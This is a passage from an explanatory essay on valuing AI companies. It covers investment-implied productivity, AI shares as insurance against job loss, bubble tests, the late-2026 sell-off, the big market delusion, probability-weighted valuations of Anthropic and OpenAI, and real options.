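
Wachter and Wachter work out how productive AI must be for this spending to break even. They assume that in 2022 the firms were only replacing equipment that wore out. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, that year's spending of $155 billion means they owned $620 billion of it. In the model, the amount of equipment firms want is proportional to its productivity. The $2,452 billion they are spending from 2024 to 2027 is enough, after replacements, to multiply their stock of equipment by about 2.7. If managers are spending sensibly, they must believe that productivity in the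 AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold.

The AI sector was only about 3% of the economy, so this boom alone adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. To allow for further breakthroughs, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further booms by 2030 | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
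| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The average gain is about 26%, but only the first row comes from the investment figures. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance because it is the point of greatest uncertainty. With a 10% chance each year, the average gain would be about 8.5%. Even the first row's figure of nearly 0.8 points a year is roughly ten times Acemoglu's productivity estimate.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends worth 1.06% of their market value. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, which Wachter and Wachter take as the AI sector's long-run growth rate. This rate is too high for total payouts, because American companies also return a lot of cash by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total payouts. If companies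 spent as much on buybacks as on dividends, the estimate would fall by about one percentage point.

Managers at several companies can also make the same mistake, as they did when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. A race makes this more likely, because each firm may be building for customers that all five expect to win. Wachter and Wachter also calculate the implied gain for each firm separately, as if it would be the only survivor, and the results range from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle. But a firm may also overspend because it fears losing its existing cloud customers, and in that case its budget is weak evidence of AI's productivity. If the boom fails to arrive, Wachter and Wachter write, the construction will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

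In their model, huge budgets can also coexist with modest interest rates. Even when AI makes up nearly the whole economy, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because growth comes in rare jumps and cautious investors can't count on the next one. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points.

### AI shares as insurance

A programmer who worries that AI will take her job can buy shares in AI companies. If she is right, the shares pay out when her wages stop. People will pay more for such an asset than its average payout is worth, as they do for fire insurance, so AI shares could be expensive even if investors forecast profits realistically.

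*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) estimates how much more. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write almost all of the paper and lists several of its errors, but anyone can recompute the prices from its formulas. The model assumes a small chance each year of a "singularity", in which total consumption rises by 50% but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies rise 3.2-fold, while those from other companies rise by only 20%.

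A dollar matters more to people who have become poorer. On Chen's assumption about how much people dislike losses, a dollar after the singularity is worth 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2 times as much as one before it. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times, so AI shares are about twice as expensive relative to dividends. If a dollar were worth the same before and after, the same formulas would give 11.8 and 9.7, a difference of about 20%. That 20% reflects the chance that AI dividends jump, and the rest of the doubling reflects the value of AI shares as insurance.

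An investor who doesn't depend on wages doesn't need this insurance and would be overpaying for it. The premium raises the price but not the cash the company will produce.

The insurance might also fail when people need it. AI could take over the programmer's job while competition keeps the price of AI work close to its running cost. AI companies would then make small profits, and she would have neither wages nor dividends. A government facing mass unemployment might tax those profits heavily. The gains could also go to founders and private investors, or to companies that don't exist yet, whose shares she can't buy. Shares would be worthless if a singularity ended in human extinction. If a fifth of singularities did, AI shares would cost 1.7 times as much as others relative to dividends, compared with twice as much without that risk.

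In Chen's model, AI shares carry an insurance premium because households can't buy enough of the AI economy to protect themselves fully. Each large listing, such as Anthropic's, should therefore reduce the premium on AI shares that were already listed. The people most at risk of losing their wages also own few shares, so they have little influence on prices.

There is little evidence for the theory that AI shares act as insurance. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but its companies' profits have also grown faster, which could explain the difference. If the theory is right, good news about AI should raise the price of these shares, yet Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia's shares around the model releases. Investors may have bought before the releases, which would hide the effect.

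### Tests for a bubble

Economists use "bubble" for the part of a price that expected future cash can't explain. Wang and Zen Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, describe several ways to detect a bubble in AI shares but don't run the tests. One way is to estimate a company's value from its expected future cash and see how far the price exceeds that value. The result depends on the estimate. Peterson's strict and lenient cases require revenues that differ by a factor of nearly four to justify the same share price, so an analyst could use this test to call the same company a bubble or a reasonable purchase.

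Statistical tests look only at how prices move. In a normal market, a high price doesn't make the next rise larger. The test known as GSADF fits

change in price = α + β × previous price

over many different periods, and looks for periods in which β is above zero, meaning that the price rises faster the higher it already is. A company's sales can grow this way too. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, so a price that followed it would have looked explosive without being a bubble. Wang and Chen therefore suggest also testing the ratio of price to sales. Another method looks for prices that climb ever faster, with swings that come closer and closer together. Its results can change considerably with the period an analyst chooses.

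The most useful test for data centres compares their revenue with their cost. Each year's revenue must cover running costs, a share of the purchase price and a return for investors. If the equipment bought with the five firms' $755 billion of spending in 2026 lasts four years and investors want a 15% return, it must bring in about $300 billion a year on top of running costs such as electricity and staff. If it lasts six years, the figure falls to about $240 billion. These figures cover only one year's spending, some of which has nothing to do with AI.

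Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centres, and less in chip makers, which already earn large profits. But they also cite research that gives a reason for caution about this judgement, because it found that a very sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely without necessarily lowering average returns afterwards.

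### The autumn sell-off and what a price fall can show

AI shares fell sharply that autumn. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Xinhua reported another fall on 4 December, which left the Nasdaq slightly below its 5 November level. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about how companies would finance data centres, whether AI spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

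These worries are mostly about the next few years. Any of several changes in investors' expectations can cause a fall of about a quarter, and most of those changes don't affect the long-run forecast.

| What investors change their minds about | Before | After | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the profits arrive, at a 15% discount rate | On schedule | Two years late | 24% |
| Return required, for a company growing 2% a year forever | 10% | 12.7% | 25% |
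| Share of AI's benefits that the company keeps | 4% | 3% | 25% |
| Chance that AI takes over most work, if the company earns nothing otherwise | 40% | 30% | 25% |

Only the last row is about whether AI will take over most of the economy. Someone who sees the price fall or recover can't tell which row caused it. Anthropic's shares rose more than 60% from their low on 24 November to their high on 3 December, while chip makers were still far below their autumn peak. It is hard to think of any news about the 2030s that could have justified such a rise in nine days.

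A fall in share prices means that raising money has become more expensive, which can change the future that investors are trying to predict. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which investors are too optimistic about AI. High share prices lead companies to build more AI equipment, and their need for money raises interest rates. Income shifts to the owners of the equipment, who save much of it, and their saving eventually brings interest rates down. If companies have built enough by the time investors recognise their mistake, share prices fall but the equipment stays, and wages end up higher than before the boom. If investors recognise it before then, construction stops and the economy returns to where it started.

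In Caballero's model, the same fall in share prices can be harmless or decisive, depending on how much companies have already built. The autumn sell-off could make rapid growth less likely even if the investors who sold were wrong about the technology. This matters more for forecasts for 2028 than for 2045, because companies can resume building once prices recover.

Investors who buy at the top can lose heavily whether or not the forecasts are right. The Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, but the internet went on to change most industries. Much of the profit went to companies such as Google and Facebook, which went public after the crash.

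## How should a valuation use a forecast this large and this uncertain?

A cautious investor could ignore the $30 trillion. *The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) gives the main argument for doing so. A market that everyone expects to be huge attracts founders who are sure they will win it and venture capitalists who are sure they can pick the winners. Each of them pays a price that makes sense only if their own company succeeds, so the companies together are priced higher than the market can justify.

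Suppose customers will eventually spend $100 billion a year on a new product, and ten start-ups enter the market. If investors value each start-up as if it will win 30% of the market, the ten valuations together require $300 billion of annual sales. Any one of the ten could reach $30 billion, so an analyst who studies a single company finds nothing obviously wrong with its price. Investors also tend to price young companies on their users or current sales (Damodaran 2019, *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*), so nobody has to state the market share needed to justify a price.

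### Adding up the winners

Damodaran tests for the delusion by doing a reverse valuation of each listed company and comparing the total revenue required with the size of the market. In August 2015, companies that sold online advertising needed a combined $523 billion of revenue by 2025 to justify their prices. His optimistic forecast for all online advertising in 2025 was $466 billion, so he concluded that investors were paying too much for the group.

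The market grew much larger than he expected. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon alone took in more than $466 billion from advertising in 2024. To justify its 2015 share price, Facebook needed $129 billion of revenue by 2025, and Meta, as the company is now called, passed that in 2023. Investors in Twitter did much worse. The test therefore depends on a forecast of the market's size, which can be as wrong as the share prices being tested.

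Damodaran did a similar calculation for AI in his August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* He values all companies that sell AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he thinks is probably conservative, and assumes a 20% operating margin. To justify that value, they would together need $5 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years, or more than $8 trillion if the market takes 15 years to mature. Their yearly revenue is now less than $250 billion, according to *A value investor's framework for AI*, fund manager Roger Montgomery's summary of Damodaran's argument.

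Whether $5 trillion is too much depends on the size of the AI market, and Damodaran's estimates of that have varied. In June he allowed $3 trillion to $4 trillion for sales to businesses, and later that month he told an interviewer that he would go to $5 trillion or $6 trillion (excessreturnspod, in *Full Transcript*). By August his scenarios ran from under $1 trillion to over $10 trillion, as Montgomery reports. They start from the $65 trillion that listed companies worldwide spent on operating costs in 2025, and leave out spending on things that AI can't replace, such as rubber and wheat. The result then depends on whether firms use AI as a tool or in place of workers, and on which pay levels, industries and countries it reaches. The $5 trillion implied by today's prices is more than the whole market if that market is worth $4 trillion, and half of it if it is worth $10 trillion.

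Damodaran's valuation of SpaceX is a good example of how to use a market estimate without basing the value on it. In *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (Damodaran, 2026), he writes that the company's $28 trillion market estimate "borders on fantasy", and guesses that the AI part counts most of the operating expenses of every business. After reading the prospectus, he still doubled his target for SpaceX's AI revenue, from $80 billion to $160 billion. But he cut the AI operating margin from 45% to 25%, because he expected competition and computing costs to keep margins low. As a result, AI operating profit rises only from $36 billion to $40 billion, and SpaceX has to invest far more to earn it.

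His estimate for the whole business rose only from $1.21 trillion to $1.22 trillion. Adding the $75 billion that SpaceX expected to raise from its offering brought the total to about $1.3 trillion. Within days of the listing, the market valued the company at about $2.7 trillion.

### What became of earlier claims

Almost any company can claim an enormous market. Levine (2026), in *SpaceX Investors Can't Complain (Correct)*, jokes that every company in history has sold things to people on Earth for money, so its market is limited only by the world's GDP. Uber estimated its market at $5.7 trillion by valuing every mile that people travel in private cars and on public transport, according to Nolan.

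| Company | Market claimed | Customers' spending, 2024 | Company's revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber (listed 2019) | $5.7 trillion | $163 billion (2.9% of the claim) | $44 billion (0.8%) |
| Airbnb (listed 2020) | $3.4 trillion | $82 billion (2.4%) | $11 billion (0.3%) |
| WeWork (abandoned its 2019 offering) | $3 trillion | Filed for bankruptcy in 2023 | |

Uber and Airbnb pass most of what customers pay to drivers and hosts. Anthropic records nearly all of what its customers pay as revenue, so its revenue is more fairly compared with customers' total spending on Uber and Airbnb. The same 2.4% to 2.9% of Anthropic's $30 trillion would be roughly $720 billion to $860 billion a year, close to what Peterson's lenient assumptions require for Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion. But Uber and Airbnb are two of the successes, and WeWork's claim was no more extravagant than theirs.

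The size of the claim was a poor guide to what shareholders would earn. Uber sold shares at $45. They spent much of the next four years below that price but had roughly doubled by mid-2025. Airbnb's shares more than doubled on their first day but were still below that first close in mid-2025. WeWork's bankers had hoped for a valuation of $47 billion, but it fell to nearer $14 billion, according to Macro Hive's *How Start Ups and VCs Get Fooled by the Big Market Delusion*.

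The internet boom offers a larger sample. Internet companies made 295 initial public offerings in the United States in 1999, more than 60% of the total. An index of a hundred young internet companies rose 250% that year and was worth $2.9 trillion at its peak. Damodaran recounts that more than two thirds of the listed online retailers then failed and Amazon lost 90% of its value. The forecast that people would shop online was right, but most of the companies whose prices relied on it disappeared.

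One huge winner can make up for several failed investments, but not for a whole industry bought at the peak. By the end of 2019, Amazon's shares cost about 17 times their December 1999 peak, a return of 15% a year for an investor who bought at that peak. An investor who had split their money equally between Amazon and two retailers that failed would have made about 9% a year. With nine failures, the return would have been less than 3% a year, well below what American government bonds paid in 1999.

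### Why prices can rise and fall without a mistake

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), University of Chicago finance professors Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explain how a boom that looks irrational after a crash could have been rational. In their model, companies first try a new technology on a small scale because nobody knows how productive it is. A failure then would hardly affect the wider economy, so investors can spread the risk across their other holdings and don't ask for a high return. Good news about the technology then pushes prices up.

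As the technology does better, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt it. After that, a disappointment would hurt everyone, and investors could no longer protect themselves by diversifying. They demand a higher return for this risk, which can lower prices even while the technology keeps improving.

Suppose a company's expected cash flow grows at 2% a year forever and investors require a 10% return. The company is worth 12.5 times next year's expected cash flow. If good news raises expected cash flow by 20% but the required return rises to 13%, the company is worth 10.9 times the original expected cash flow, so its price falls by 13%.

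Pástor and Veronesi found price patterns like this among American railways before the Civil War and internet companies around 2000. They stress that the rise and fall is visible only afterwards. People remember the technologies that succeeded, but investors at the time could not know which ones would. Investors can't use the model to judge whether a particular price is right, but it means that a crash in AI shares wouldn't show that the buyers had been foolish. It also suggests that investors should no longer treat AI as a small side bet, because companies already spend so much on data centres that even diversified investors would find it hard to avoid losses if AI failed.

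### The case for counting a huge outcome

An investor who ignores a small chance of enormous success will also get the price wrong. A company that grows by 20% a year for ten years becomes about 6 times as large. Suppose another company has an even chance of growing by 40% a year or not growing at all. Its average growth rate is also 20%, but on average it becomes about 15 times as large, because if it succeeds it becomes 29 times as large. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi argued that this effect could help explain the high prices of technology shares, since nobody knew how profitable those companies would become.

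The usual way to handle this is to value the company separately in each possible future and then average the values, weighted by how likely each future is. Take an extreme success in which an AI company makes $1 trillion of free cash flow in year ten, which then grows by 2% a year. That is more than eight times Nvidia's profit last year. At a 15% discount rate, the cash from year eleven onwards is worth about $1.9 trillion today:

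$1,000 billion × 1.02 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02) ÷ 1.15¹⁰ ≈ $1,940 billion

At a 10% discount rate, the same cash is worth $4.9 trillion. If every outcome except the extreme success were worth nothing, that success would need a 67% chance at the 15% rate, or a 26% chance at the 10% rate, to justify paying $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, the lower of its two reported first-day values.

Even a 26% chance is demanding, because all four steps from capable AI to AI companies' profits have to go right, and this company also has to beat its rivals. If all five are equally likely, each needs about a 77% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. At the 15% rate, each needs 92%. Someone who gives even odds that AI will be able to do most office work within a few years would have to be almost certain about several of the later steps.

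Other outcomes are worth something, of course. The probabilities and cash flows in this table are invented, and the discount rate is 10%.

| Outcome | Free cash flow in year ten ($bn) | Value today ($bn) | Probability | Contribution ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over much paid work and this company leads | 1,000 | 4,916 | 10% | 492 |
| Large market, shared with several rivals | 200 | 983 | 30% | 295 |
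| Useful AI, but competition keeps prices low | 50 | 246 | 40% | 98 |
| The company fails | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **100%** | **885** |

More than half of the total comes from an outcome with a one-in-ten chance. An analyst who gave that outcome no chance and moved its 10% to the low-price outcome would value the company at about $420 billion. One who gave it a 20% chance, taking the extra 10% from the low-price outcome, would get $1.35 trillion. No evidence can distinguish a 10% chance from a 20% chance for an event that has never happened, so reasonable people can disagree about the price by a factor of three.

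Published valuations of Anthropic this autumn differed even more. The research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth $144 billion, and that justifying a $2 trillion price would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 (Dina (2026), in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*). Damodaran valued it at $1.48 trillion, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ. He expected nearly $1 trillion of revenue in 2036, with $200 billion as the worst case and $1.5 trillion as the best. His valuation is almost the same as the offering price, using the larger count of Anthropic's shares, but about a third below the early December price.

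Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, values the company at less than $1 billion without using a cash flow model, and doubts that anyone can describe what the AI industry will look like in five years. He argues that a private equity buyer can use a valuation to discipline a real decision, because the buyer has a business plan and a date for selling and can later check the result against the plan, whereas with Anthropic the inputs matter far more than the mathematics.

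Phalippou is right that a forecast of distant cash flows can't reveal a company's true value. But investors still have to decide whether to buy at the price on offer, and refusing to forecast doesn't make the company worth almost nothing. A table of outcomes at least shows buyers what they would have to believe to justify the price. Damodaran goes further by replacing single inputs, such as the size of the AI market, with ranges, so his model produces a distribution of values. He told excessreturnspod that this counters hubris because it shows how wrong his estimate could be.

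### Errors that change the answer

Counting the same risk twice is the easiest mistake to make. Venture capitalists often use discount rates of 15% or more to allow for companies that fail. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% has the same effect as assuming a 4.3% chance each year that the company will fail and leave nothing. Someone who uses the 15% rate and also gives failure a 20% probability has therefore counted the risk of failure twice. In the table, switching to 15% while keeping the same probabilities cuts the value from $885 billion to about $350 billion.

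The probabilities should account for events that may hurt one company alone, such as losing its customers to a rival. The discount rate should account for the risk that remains after investors diversify, such as a collapse in AI spending that drags down the whole market. That risk may well justify a rate above 10% for an AI company. But if the shares pay out mainly when people lose their wages, their value as insurance would lower the rate.

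Investors can repeat the big market delusion by giving companies chances of success that add up to more than 100%. Suppose that only one company can make $1 trillion a year, and that any company that fails to do so is worth nothing. At the 15% rate, Anthropic's $1.3 trillion price requires a 67% chance of being that company, and the $1.4 trillion that investors were discussing for OpenAI requires 72%. Those chances add up to 139%, so at least one of the prices is too high. At the 10% rate they add up to 55%, which is possible but leaves only 45% for Google, Meta, SpaceX, the Chinese developers and the chance that nobody succeeds.

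If an analyst assumes that both companies win, they would need a combined $8 trillion of revenue at a cash margin of 25%, more than the $5 trillion to $6 trillion that Damodaran was willing to accept for the whole market.

When a company sells new shares to pay for its growth, the buyers get part of every later profit, which is easy to overlook. If OpenAI covered its projected $278 billion cash shortfall by selling shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the new investors would own about a sixth of the company. At half that valuation, they would own 28%. An analyst can subtract the $278 billion from future cash flow or reduce the existing owners' stake, but shouldn't do both, since that would count the shortfall twice.

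Shares in the same private company can also carry different rights. Investors in late funding rounds often get extra protection, such as being paid first in a sale. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* cites research finding that the headline valuations of highly valued start-ups average about 48% more than the fair value of their ordinary shares. A buyer of ordinary shares shouldn't assume that the price in the last private round was for the same kind of share.

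The value of the extreme outcome to shareholders also depends on courts, taxes and money working roughly as they do now, but that outcome would give governments their strongest reasons to intervene. OpenAI warned early investors that it may be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". If shareholders could collect their profits in only half of the cases where the company succeeded spectacularly, the value in the table would fall from $885 billion to about $640 billion.

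Even if investors could collect the profits, the money might buy less of what they wanted. If machines made most goods almost free, rich people would compete for things that machines can't produce, such as land in a particular city, and the prices of those things could rise much faster than profits. Adjusting for ordinary inflation would not account for this.

### The value of being able to stop

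Managers can wait, expand or give up as they learn more. Economists call these choices real options, by analogy with financial options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something. An ordinary cash flow forecast assumes instead that managers make every decision today and stick to it.

Suppose an AI company spends $50 billion now on research that has a 30% chance of success. After two years it can spend another $100 billion on data centres, which will then be worth $400 billion if the research succeeded and $20 billion if it failed. The discount rate is 10%. If the company had to build the data centres either way, the project would lose money:

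(0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 20 − 100) ÷ 1.1² − 50 ≈ −$22 billion

If it can cancel them when the research fails, the project is worth doing:

0.3 × (400 − 100) ÷ 1.1² − 50 ≈ +$24 billion

In this example, the right to stop is worth $46 billion, and a forecast that fixes the spending in advance leaves out that value. Using a single discount rate for both the project and the option isn't strictly correct, because the value of an option is riskier than the value of the underlying project.

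Anthropic has given up much of that right. Roughly 70% of its cloud contracts can't be cancelled, by Tully's count. If the company in the example had to pay $70 billion of the second stage even after a failure, the project would be worth −$16 billion, nearly as bad as having no choice at all. The contracts secure computing power that rivals may struggle to get, but they turn an option into something closer to a debt. Damodaran (2026) notes in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that the commitments expose Anthropic to default risk and that its bonds are rated BB+, just below investment grade.

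*Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* proposes using real options to value companies that build or adopt AI. The method starts with an ordinary cash flow valuation and adds a separate value for AI, which the analyst divides into milestones such as launching a model or getting a regulator's approval. Each milestone has its own probability and a value that accounts for the baseline business, the operating gain, the options it opens up, and the costs of regulation and execution. Analysts who disagree about the price can then identify which milestone they disagree about.

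The probabilities come from a panel of experts who compare pairs of factors that affect success and say which factor in each pair matters more. These comparisons make the experts' opinions consistent but don't ensure that they are accurate. The method has been tried once, on an energy software company, and the method's developers present that trial as a demonstration rather than evidence that it predicts prices.

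Real options have been used to defend very high prices before. In *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies* (2000), Eduardo Schwartz and Mark Moon simulated thousands of possible futures for Amazon, including bankruptcy. They found that a price that looked absurd could be rational if sales were growing fast enough and future growth was uncertain enough, but also that small changes in the assumptions changed the value enormously.

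An option is worth a lot only if rivals can't use it too. Anthropic's option to move into drug discovery or robotics is valuable to the extent that it has models, data or contracts that OpenAI and Google lack. If all three can enter, they will probably compete away much of the profit, and an analyst who added the option's full value to each company would again be valuing all three as if each had won the same market. The forecast may also include the opportunity already. An analyst who has counted drug royalties in the extreme outcome would count them twice by adding an option on drug discovery.
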